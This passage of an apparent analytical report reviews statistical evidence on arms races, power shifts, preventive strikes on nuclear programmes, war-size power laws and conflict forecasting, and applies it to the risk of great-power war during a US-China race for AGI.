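Suppose a declining state knows that its rival has a twelve-month lead but is unsure whether conversion will be slow or fast. The rival's future chance of winning is 31 per cent if conversion is slow and 70 per cent if it is fast. In the two-year model of preventive war, the declining state prefers to attack if the rival's expected chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent, so it attacks only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that conversion will be fast. A state that also feared for its independence might attack even if it were much less sure.

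Analysts have to use budgets, speeches and leaked documents to infer how worried a government is. Public AI test results are a poor guide, because some leaders will read a record score as proof of an imminent military threat and others will ignore it.

CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. This would improve estimates of capability much more than estimates of conversion. CNAS also warns that AGI's emergence might be neither a single event nor observable, in which case governments could disagree about whether it had happened. One of the main questions in the volume by Kreps and colleagues is whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than what follows.

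## Testing the models against the historical record

Political scientists test the models of arms races and power shifts by looking for conditions that made war more common in the past.

### Dyad-years and rare wars

Each row in a typical data set is a dyad-year, such as India and Pakistan in 1965. One column is 1 if the pair went to war that year and 0 if not. The others describe conditions that might affect the risk of war, such as a shared border or an arms race. Many studies also cover militarised disputes, because these are much more common than wars.

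Researchers then usually fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each condition by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability:

P(war) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose z is −6 for a pair of states that are not racing, so their chance of war is 0.25 per cent a year. If the coefficient for an arms race is 0.7, a race raises z to −5.3 and doubles the chance of war to 0.5 per cent a year, which is still very low.

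King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, compiled data on every pair of countries since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of 303,814 dyad-years, or 0.34 per cent, were at war. The middle row of this table uses their figure, and the other two rows use illustrative figures.

| Pair of states | Yearly risk of war | Doubled risk | Extra wars in 1,000 dyad-years |
|---|---|---|---|
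| Distant states with little contact | 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 0.1 |
| Average pair | 0.34 per cent | 0.68 per cent | 3.4 |
| Hostile neighbours | 3 per cent | 6 per cent | 30 |

A researcher could truthfully report a doubled risk for every row, so King and Zeng recommend giving both probabilities whenever possible. A five-year war also counts five times towards their 0.34 per cent, so war onset is rarer still.

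Logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, and the size of the error depends mainly on the number of wars. In a model with no explanatory variables, the estimated log-odds of war are too low by roughly one divided by twice the number of wars. The error is about 0.05 for ten wars and 0.0005 for 1,042.

The usual way of calculating probabilities adds another error in the same direction, because it ignores uncertainty about z. Suppose the best estimate of z gives a 0.34 per cent chance of war, but z could easily be one unit higher or lower. The chance would then be 0.92 or 0.13 per cent, an average of 0.52 per cent. King and Zeng's method corrects both errors.

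They also recommend a much cheaper way to collect data. Researchers can study every dyad-year at war and a small random sample of peaceful ones, then correct for the peaceful ones they left out. For example, they could sample 1,042 peaceful dyad-years to match the 1,042 at war. The full data contain 291 peaceful dyad-years for each one at war, so researchers would divide the estimated odds of war by 291. A pair of states with an 80 per cent chance of war in the sample would then have a corrected yearly risk of 1.4 per cent.

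King and Zeng estimate that this could save up to 99 per cent of the variable costs of collecting data. Researchers could spend the savings on better measures of what matters in the bargaining models, such as how leaders expected their country's power to change.

### Do arms races lead to war?

The best-known test of the link between arms races and war is Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which found that 23 of 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Wallace concluded that arms races are at least an important early warning of escalation.

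Critics objected to how Wallace had identified arms races. He multiplied the smoothed growth rates of the two states' military strength, so that a high score would require both to expand rapidly. But the index could also classify a one-sided build-up as a race. A pair in which one state grows by 50 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent scores 100 (50 × 2), the same as a pair in which both grow by 10 per cent (10 × 10).

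The world wars caused another problem, because he counted each pair of enemies separately. If four allies fight three enemies, a single war can count as up to 12 cases. These cases are not independent, since some of the countries joined only because others were already fighting.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes from the earlier study and used a different arms race index. In one of his tests, covering major powers from 1816 to 1970, 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of 73 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. But with only 13 arms race disputes, the true rate at which such disputes escalate could plausibly lie anywhere between 5 and 54 per cent, so the test could not rule out a large effect either.

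In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Susan Sample (1997) tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

| Test | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
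|---|---|---|
| Original study, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82 per cent) | 3 of 71 (4 per cent) |
| Recoded disputes, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23 per cent) | 9 of 73 (12 per cent) |
| Larger set of disputes, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26 per cent) | 17 of 204 (8 per cent) |

In the last row, about 12 per cent of all disputes became wars. If arms races made no difference, one would expect about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed a race to become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. The rates in the second and third rows are fairly similar, so much of the disagreement between Diehl and Sample probably comes from the size of their samples.

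All three tests begin with a dispute, so they cannot detect successful deterrence. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, of which 4 become wars, while the others have 50 disputes, of which 10 become wars. A study of disputes would find that racing doubles the chance of escalation, from 20 to 40 per cent. But only 4 per cent of the racing pairs go to war, compared with 10 per cent of the others, so racing has made war less likely.

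*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addressed this problem by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, they found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. They found no sign of deterrence, even when they modelled the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. More recent data on rivals, with a provisional measure of mutual build-ups, show a similar pattern. Of 95 confrontations that followed a build-up, 21 per cent led to wars with at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 8 per cent of the 2,229 other confrontations.

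### When rivalry causes both the race and the war

A correlation this consistent could still arise without arms races causing any wars. Suppose 1,000 pairs of states have a bitter quarrel over territory and 1,000 have a mild one. Of these, 600 of the bitter rivals and 100 of the mild rivals race. Whether or not they race, 20 per cent of the bitter rivals and 2 per cent of the mild rivals go to war. Altogether, 17 per cent of the racing pairs fight, compared with 8 per cent of the others, so racing appears to double the risk even though it has no effect in this example.

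Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Rider, Findley and Diehl addressed this question in 2011 by studying arms races as part of longer rivalries. They compared a race with what the same rivals might have done without one. Earlier researchers had often compared races with disputes between states that had few other reasons to fight.

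Later work on the causes of arms races makes the worry more serious. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) found that races are most likely in territorial rivalries and soon after a new leader takes office. Territory is also one of the issues states most often go to war over. A regression can control for whether a rivalry is territorial, but a yes-or-no variable records much less than historians know about how bitter the dispute was.

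In *Military Spending and War*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) tested the effect of arming using data on military spending in 161 countries over 75 years. They found no statistically significant link between higher spending and conflict in the short run. A 12 per cent rise in spending was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the chance of conflict ten years later. Since countries in the data were in conflict 26 per cent of the time, that is a fall of only about half a percentage point.

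Countries often spend more because they expect a war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore regard their estimates as an upper limit on any harm. Economic growth could cause the opposite error if countries that become richer spend more on their forces and also have fewer rebellions.

Their findings are more consistent with the research on arms races than they first appear. Most of the conflicts in the country data are civil wars, and a rise in one country's spending need not be part of a race. Their data on pairs of countries included only 61 conflicts. Joint spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between the two countries, but it did seem to reduce conflict when the measure of conflict also included support for each other's enemies.

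Mutual build-ups between hostile states are a useful warning sign, because escalation rates are two to three times higher after them in most of these tests. The evidence that halting a build-up would prevent a war is much weaker.

### Do power shifts lead to war?

Power transition theory predicts war when a rising state catches up with the dominant one. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested it in their 1980 book *The War Ledger*. Among the leading powers, they found wars only in periods when one state was overtaking another, and about half of those periods led to war. But their test covered only about 20 periods, and it identified overtaking from economic output, which leaders before the Second World War had no figures for.

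A test of preventive war needs to measure the shift in power that leaders expected, and one convenient substitute is the shift that later occurred. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter in an online textbook, uses this substitute when it compares future changes in the balance of power with the likelihood of a dispute. The substitute can mislead even when the theory is right. Suppose a state would have raised its chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.6, but its rival attacked first and kept it at 0.3. The data would show a war with no shift in power, even though fear of a shift caused the war.

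In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson avoided this problem by building a statistical model to predict each state's future power and using its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

Bell and Johnson's result is the most direct statistical support for the theory. It also matches the theory's prediction that the declining state is the one that attacks. But their model could make predictions only from the available data, so it would miss a secret weapons programme. Leaders may also have been more frightened or more complacent than the figures justified.

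How leaders pay for a war may also affect whether it happens. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extended Douglas Lemke's study of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and found evidence that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely. The paper's formal model implies that the most dangerous power shifts are extreme but relatively improbable. A small chance that a rival is about to reach AGI would fit that description, but the paper's historical test concerns interest rates, not this implication.

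Historians can sometimes find leaders' reasons for going to war in archives, which show motives that statistics on budgets and steel production cannot. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that historians' accounts reveal "better now than later" thinking in many decisions to go to war. However, historians write more about wars than about crises that ended without war. If leaders thought the same way in 50 other cases and then waited, the motive would be common among wars but still a poor predictor of them.

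### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear facilities are a closer comparison with an AI race than most wars are, because a state attacks a technology before its rival can use it, often hoping to avoid a full-scale war. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two countries had very different foreign policy interests.

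Attacks that states considered but did not carry out are valuable to include because they show cases where a motive for war existed but war did not follow. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first nuclear test in 1964, but decided against it. A list of completed attacks would omit this case, although it resembles a possible confrontation over AI more closely than Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor does.

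Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later by bombing three sites. Kocher's essay *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, written before the strikes, had described an American war to stop an Iranian bomb as preventive. The case fits all three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions, but those had existed for decades, so they cannot explain why the attack came in 2025.

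The decision rule for sabotage may better explain the timing. In 2024, Israel damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah, which probably raised the chance of success and reduced the expected harm from retaliation. An analyst who tracked only Iran's nuclear progress would have missed both changes.

In July 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by one to two years, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were in open conflict again. A model that treats a limited strike as a single decision with one set of consequences can miss this kind of renewed fighting.

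These cases are also an imperfect guide to AI. Many of the attacks took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied attacks on heavy water production in Nazi-occupied Norway. Most of the states attacked had no nuclear weapons, although Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that Israel did not face in 1981 or 2025.

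### Building the game into the statistics

Bargaining also makes the models harder to test, because successful settlements prevent wars that would otherwise appear in the data. Suppose 20 states each face a rival whose power is about to jump, and 18 of them receive enough concessions to make peace worthwhile, so only two wars follow. A regression that omits the concessions would make power shifts look fairly harmless, even if all 20 states would have fought without concessions. In such data, 1990, the year of the German settlement, looks like any other peaceful year.

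The most dangerous military investments may also be missing from the record if the threat of attack deterred states from making them, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. The shifts in power that did occur could then look safer than the ones leaders avoided.

The following game shows how anticipation can hide a strong effect. State A decides whether to challenge State B and, if challenged, B either yields or fights. A gains 3 if B yields and loses 3 if B fights. B's gain from fighting instead of yielding is −3 if it is weak, 0 if it is moderately strong and 3 if it is strong. Each state also has motives that the researcher cannot see, so it does not always choose the option with the higher payoff. It chooses an option whose payoff is d higher than the alternative's with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

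| B's strength | Chance that A challenges | Chance that B fights if challenged | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 94 per cent | 5 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Middling | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Strong | 6 per cent | 95 per cent | 6 per cent |

Strength greatly affects both decisions, but weak and strong states have almost the same chance of war. An ordinary logistic regression that used B's strength to predict war would find hardly any effect, because it can only fit a probability that steadily rises or falls with strength. A researcher could let the regression fit a curve, but would first need a reason to expect one.

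Curtis Signorino (1999) developed a strategic estimator to deal with this problem. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down the game, including who moves first and what each state can do.
2. Each payoff becomes a sum of measured conditions, such as strength or alliances, multiplied by unknown coefficients. A random term covers motives that the researcher cannot measure.
3. The estimator starts with the last move and calculates the chance that B fights. It then uses this chance to calculate what A can expect from a challenge.
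4. It searches for the coefficients that would make the choices in the historical data most likely.

Signorino showed with simulated data that ordinary logistic regression can seriously mislead when states anticipate each other in this way. The strategic estimator avoids those errors if the researcher has chosen the right game. If B could have offered a compromise, or if A attacked because it feared its future decline, the two-move game above would be wrong, and so could the coefficients.

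The estimator also needs more information than a record of war and peace. In the example, a peaceful year could mean that A never challenged B or that B gave way, and the two have very different implications. Diplomatic records may distinguish them for a famous crisis, but for thousands of ordinary dyad-years, perhaps nobody knows whether one government seriously considered a challenge.

### Significant results can predict poorly

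Even a real and statistically significant effect may be of little use for predicting individual wars. Suppose an analyst had predicted war after every arms race in Sample's table and peace in every other dispute. The analyst would have correctly predicted 14 wars, missed 17 and raised 39 false alarms, and 78 per cent of the predictions would have been correct. Predicting peace in every dispute would have been correct 88 per cent of the time, but would have missed all 31 wars.

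In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke tested how well two influential models of civil war predict its onset. Many of the variables in these models were statistically significant, but some of them added little to the accuracy of the predictions. The model by James Fearon and David Laitin did not give any civil war in its own data a probability above one half.

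A threshold of one half is demanding for rare events, and a model that raises a country's estimated risk from 1 to 10 per cent could still be very useful. The more important test is whether the model separates dangerous cases from safe ones in data not used to fit it. A model can match the past closely by fitting accidental features of particular wars, then fail on new cases. Carroll and Kenkel's measure of power was more convincing than the usual ratio partly because they tested it on such data.

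Causal research still has value despite this criticism. An arms race could make war more likely without making it probable, just as smoking can cause a disease that most smokers never get. But a policymaker who wants to know the chance of war next year needs evidence that a model predicts accurately, and a statistically significant coefficient does not provide it.

### What carries over to AI

Very few past cases resemble two nuclear-armed rivals facing a fast, AI-driven shift in power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare, even when rivals without nuclear weapons are counted. The record probably contains fewer than ten such shifts between nuclear rivals, but suppose it contained ten and none had led to war. If the chance of war in each case were as high as 26 per cent, ten peaceful outcomes would still occur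 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose the largest shift in the data is five percentage points in one state's chance of winning, and the analyst wants to estimate the risk of war for a shift of 40 points. The average pair of states has a yearly war risk of 0.34 per cent. A logistic regression will still produce a probability for the 40-point shift, by extending a pattern from much smaller shifts.

| Effect of each one-point shift | Risk after a 5-point shift | Risk after a 40-point shift |
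|---|---|---|
| Odds of war rise by 5 per cent | 0.43 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| Odds of war rise by 10 per cent | 0.55 per cent | 13 per cent |

There have been so few wars that the data could hardly distinguish the two rows for a shift of five points, but the rows imply very different dangers for a shift of 40. Nuclear weapons add to the uncertainty because they might cancel most of the effect of a shift. More dyad-years between distant, friendly countries would not reduce this uncertainty.

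The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans advocated a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but the government did not start one. This counts against the most pessimistic predictions, especially since Burdette and Demelash consider a war to preserve an AGI monopoly more likely than a war to prevent one. However, American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, which weakens the precedent. The government might have thought differently about a war if it had known the monopoly would end in 1949.

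An analyst studying the United States and China can still use the statistical results to decide which conditions to watch. A mutual build-up is more worrying when it accompanies a territorial dispute such as the one over Taiwan, and a state that expects to grow stronger should expect its rival to be more tempted to attack. The attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that analysts should track an attack's chance of success and the likely damage from retaliation as closely as the technology itself. The historical coefficients are much less useful for estimating the size of the risk, because a doubling of the odds of war between two ordinary rivals is almost no guide to the odds between two nuclear powers racing for AGI.

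## Setting base rates and making forecasts

Studies of past disputes show which conditions raise the risk of war, but a forecast also needs a starting probability. Forecasters usually take this from a base rate, then adjust it for how the present differs from the past. Both steps are difficult for large wars, which are rare and vary enormously in size.

### Richardson's two regularities

Besides developing equations for arms races, Richardson found that wars begin at random but at a constant average rate, so a peaceful year doesn't change the chance of war the next year. He also found that the sizes of wars follow a power law, under which every tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by the same factor.

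Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53. This means that the share of those wars with at least x deaths is

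(x/7,061)^(−0.53)

A million deaths is 142 times the floor, and 142^(−0.53) is 0.07, so about 7 per cent of wars above the floor should kill at least a million soldiers. The last column of the table assumes that wars above the floor keep starting at their historical rate of 51 in 181 years.

| Battle deaths | Share of wars above the floor | Average time between such wars |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 25 per cent | 14 years |
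| 1 million or more | 7 per cent | 49 years |
| 10 million or more | 2 per cent | 166 years |

Averages are unreliable when sizes follow this curve. Wars ten times as deadly are only about 70 per cent rarer, so the largest wars contribute most to the average. If war deaths had no upper limit, the average would be infinite. In a real sample, the average depends mostly on the largest war. The Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths add 175,000 to the average for Clauset's 95 wars, although the median war killed only about 7,900.

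No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average number of deaths per war must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used this limit to estimate that average. They stretched the scale of war deaths so that the world's whole population, then 7.2 billion, became infinity, then fitted a curve to the stretched data and converted the result back. A war with 10 million deaths hardly moves on the stretched scale, while one that killed half of humanity would move from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion. Their data covered 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. Among conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, they estimated that the true average was about twice the average in the data.

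Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War in any 100-year period. The best-fitting curve on its own gives about 37 per cent, and shifting its exponent by one standard error in either direction changes that to 23 or 55 per cent. Even with perfect data on past wars, a forecaster would have only one war of this size to learn from.

The size of a war is also very hard to predict once it has begun. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts since 1946. It found that the largest wars became large by escalating, and that deaths rose about as often as they fell. The fitted curve implies a roughly 2 per cent chance that a war's next year will be at least ten times as deadly. Very large civil wars tend to die down, but wars between states carry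 a persistent risk of further escalation. This difference is less certain than the general pattern, because only 97 of the yearly comparisons came from wars between states.

### Is the long peace a trend?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace", because the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war despite many crises. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war and other violence have declined, partly because of modern states and commerce. If he is right, a base rate calculated from a period that includes both world wars is too high for today.

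Cirillo and Taleb replied that large wars are so rare that a few decades without one prove nothing. In their data, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people began 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts start at random, 52 per cent of the gaps between them should last 60 years or more. Adjusting past deaths for population growth cuts the average gap to 35 years, but 18 per cent of gaps would still last at least 60 years.

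Clauset reached a similar conclusion about wars between states. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter. Only five such wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But when he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62 per cent of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet. That figure counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years from 1823 to 2003. For the 64 years from 1940 alone, a rough calculation gives a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer large wars if the risk was constant. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

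The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made the same argument about systemic wars, which engulf the leading powers. The Mershon Center's project summary *An End to War?* gives his estimate of two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, 70 years of peace would happen by luck 24 per cent of the time. The chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 150 years of peace, the same period that Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* reported from his work.

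Braumoeller also found that states had become more willing to start conflicts. In a passage from his book *Only the Dead*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he wrote that the rate at which they started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. A PRIO review found this evidence fairly convincing, but objected that Pinker had described an uneven, reversible decline that came mostly after 1945.

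The strongest evidence for a decline in war comes from Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm*. They criticised the Correlates of War data, which Clauset used, for leaving out early wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The data contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, so the nineteenth century looks more peaceful than it was. They instead used a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, about 82 wars would have started between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

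The result is weaker for larger wars. The old rate would have produced about 40 wars with more than 4,178 deaths after 1950. The list contains 28, and a shortfall this large would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the rate had not changed. For much larger wars, the difference is statistically significant only if the analyst adjusts for population. But Spagat and colleagues calculated that their test would miss a real 30 per cent fall in the rate of these wars more than half the time, so not finding a decline is poor evidence that there was none.

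Other researchers have searched for the date of any change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, did not choose dates in advance, and found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. *Pi-Change* (2026) found breaks at the two world wars, but this is weaker confirmation because it gave its algorithm 1914 and 1939 as expected dates of change.

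Part of the dispute is about whether to divide battle deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found little evidence of a decline in battle deaths, but clearer evidence when it divided them by world population. Dividing by population helps estimate an average person's risk of dying in war. Clauset objects that it assumes everyone contributes equally to violence, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier.

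Conventional wars have probably become less frequent since 1950. It is much less clear whether the chance of the very largest wars has changed. A war between nuclear powers over AI would be one of them.

### A base rate for the United States and China

A forecaster still has to turn a worldwide rate into an estimate for one pair of countries. Several comparisons are defensible, and they give quite different estimates. The first row of this table uses King and Zeng's figure for all pairs of states since the Second World War.

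| Comparison | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| An average pair of states is at war | 0.34 per cent | 3 per cent |
| A war as large as the Second World War begins somewhere | 0.56 per cent | 5 per cent |
| The United States and China go to war (once in 77 years) | 1.3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| A systemic war begins somewhere | 2 per cent | 18 per cent |

The third row counts the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953. China had no nuclear weapons then, so a forecaster could reasonably give that war less weight. The first row includes many pairs of distant countries with nothing to fight about, so its rate is too low for two rivals. Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they describe different events. They are more useful for checking a forecast made by another method. A forecaster who puts the ten-year risk at 60 per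 cent should be able to explain why the present is so much more dangerous than any of these comparisons.

The risk of conflict between two states can change over time even if the rate for the world is constant. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts in the same pair of states. Short gaps were common, but a few lasted for decades. For pairs that clashed again within about 55 years, the fitted curve implies a 27 per cent chance of a new conflict in the second year of peace and a 7 per cent chance in the eleventh. Most of these conflicts were threats or minor uses of force, so the figures do not apply to major wars, but they do suggest that a forecaster should raise the estimate after a clash and then lower it slowly.

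### When technology changes the rate

Forecasting from any of these base rates means assuming that the future will resemble the past. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a great-power war is normally 0.5 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over 30 years. If an AI race raised the annual risk to 2 per cent for ten of those years, the 30-year risk would be 26 per cent. Forecasters can't get the size or length of that increase from historical averages, so they have to estimate both from the bargaining models and from judgements about how fast power will shift.

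Clauset calls it a profound mystery that the rate of war looks so constant when population, trade, technology and the number of states have all changed so much. One explanation he offers is that more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia have offset fewer in Europe. If so, the worldwide rate could stay the same while the risk of war between two particular countries changed greatly.

The rate might also look constant partly because there is so little data. Large wars, by Clauset's definition, have begun about once every 7.5 years. If AI doubled that rate, a standard statistical test would need about 70 years of new data to have a good chance of detecting the change, which is too long for forecasters to wait.

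### Forecasting violence month by month

Researchers build forecasting systems to improve on long-run averages by using recent data. One of the best known is ViEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, developed at PRIO and Uppsala University. It predicts monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for small squares on a map. Its inputs include recent fighting in and near each place, and slower-changing conditions such as population, economic development and political institutions.

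The ViEWS team has also run two competitions for outside researchers. In the first, 15 teams predicted changes in the number of deaths (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*). One task covered October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future when the teams submitted their forecasts. The second attracted 13 teams with 23 models, according to PRIO. Teams had to state how uncertain they were instead of giving a single number (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*). They forecast deaths in each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025.

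The organisers need a scoring rule to compare such forecasts. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. If the true chance is 10 per cent, that forecast scores 0.09 on average, and any other forecast does worse. Forecasters can therefore expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

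*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), an entry in the second competition, lists its three scoring measures:

- The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to quantities such as deaths.
- The ignorance score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it severely punishes a team that called the outcome almost impossible.
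- The interval score rewards a narrow range of predicted deaths but adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside it.

To see how the first measure works, suppose a country has a 90 per cent chance of no deaths next month and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000. A forecast with those probabilities scores 10 if nobody dies and 810 if 1,000 people do, for an average of 90. A single prediction of 100 deaths, which is the correct average, scores 180. A prediction of no deaths scores 100, almost as good as the perfect forecast, even though it gives no warning. This is why simple baselines are hard to beat where violence is rare.

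PRIO reported that models in the first competition predicted changes in deaths better than a baseline. Models that captured how violence recurs and spreads to nearby places did particularly well, even with very few other inputs. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) found in *United they stand* that a simple combination of all the entries beat the average entry. This is a fairly weak test, since a combination can beat the average entry without beating the best one.

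These successes help only a little in forecasting great-power war, because most of the violence in the data is within states. The Correlates of War project counts 191 civil wars since 1946 but only 38 wars between states. A system that relies on recent fighting also has little information to use when two countries are at peace. Hegre (2020) reported that an early version of ViEWS overestimated the risk that existing conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful.

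*Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, by the Dutch research organisation HCSS, tested forecasts of conflict between states. HCSS expected automatically collected news reports of events to improve the predictions, but they did not. It concluded that models of how such conflicts begin needed more work, and proposed a competition devoted to that problem.

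### Why better data may not be enough

In *Conflict Forecasting and Its Limits* (2017), Chadefaux argued that forecasters need to know why their predictions fail. If the cause is poor data or weak models, accuracy should improve gradually. If some wars depend on accidents or on information that leaders hide, accuracy will eventually stop improving, however much data researchers collect. Gartzke's comparison of war to a coin toss implies such a limit.

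Investors have a strong financial reason to predict wars, and Chadefaux used historical government bond prices to see how well they did. He found that they tended to underestimate the risk before a war began and were surprised when it did. We would expect this if the causes of war include private information. It does not prove that the wars were unpredictable, since investors may have ignored available warnings.

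Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting Armed Conflict*, doubted that large amounts of data would produce good forecasts without a theory of conflict. Automated searches of news and social media may detect rising tension, but they are much less likely to predict exactly when and where a rare war will start. Cederman and Weidmann expected more from short-range forecasts within limited areas. An AI race is harder to forecast because forecasters want to look years ahead, and the rules of the contest may change in the meantime.

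### Expert, crowd and AI forecasts

Human forecasters can take account of a new technology that no data set yet covers, but their answers depend heavily on exactly what they are asked. "War between the United States and China" might mean a declared war, a conflict with a thousand deaths or any exchange of fire. A forecast of a Chinese attack on Taiwan includes attacks in which the United States stays out, and omits US-Chinese wars that start elsewhere.

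Surveys of experts often report how many people agree with a statement rather than how likely they think it is. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, surveyed 357 strategists for a report it published in early 2025. About 40 per cent expected another world war within ten years, and 65 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 40 out of 100 experts put the chance of a world war at 55 per cent and the other 60 put it at 5 per cent, 40 per cent would expect one, but the average estimate would be 25 per cent.

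In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert gave a 5 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent. Superforecasters have better records on ordinary political questions, but nuclear experts know more about how a crisis might go wrong, so both estimates are worth considering.

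AI systems can now answer the same questions in far greater numbers. The institute's ForecastBench project gives people and AI models identical questions about future events. In October 2025 it reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in that comparison. That is roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster who is always 91 per cent sure and one who is always 89 per cent sure. The institute projected that AI models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4.5, so the gap may already have closed.

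If AI forecasters matched human forecasters on such a test, they would be useful for tracking a crisis, since they can update hundreds of estimates every day. The result would be much weaker evidence of their skill at forecasting great-power war, because most test questions have answers within months and many concern events with plenty of precedents. Models that learned from the same texts may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different sources.

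### Why centuries of data cannot settle a small risk

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a great-power war at 0.5 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. Over a century, the first estimate implies a 39 per cent chance of war and the second a 63 per cent chance. The table shows what each forecaster would expect from 200 years of observation if the risk never changed.

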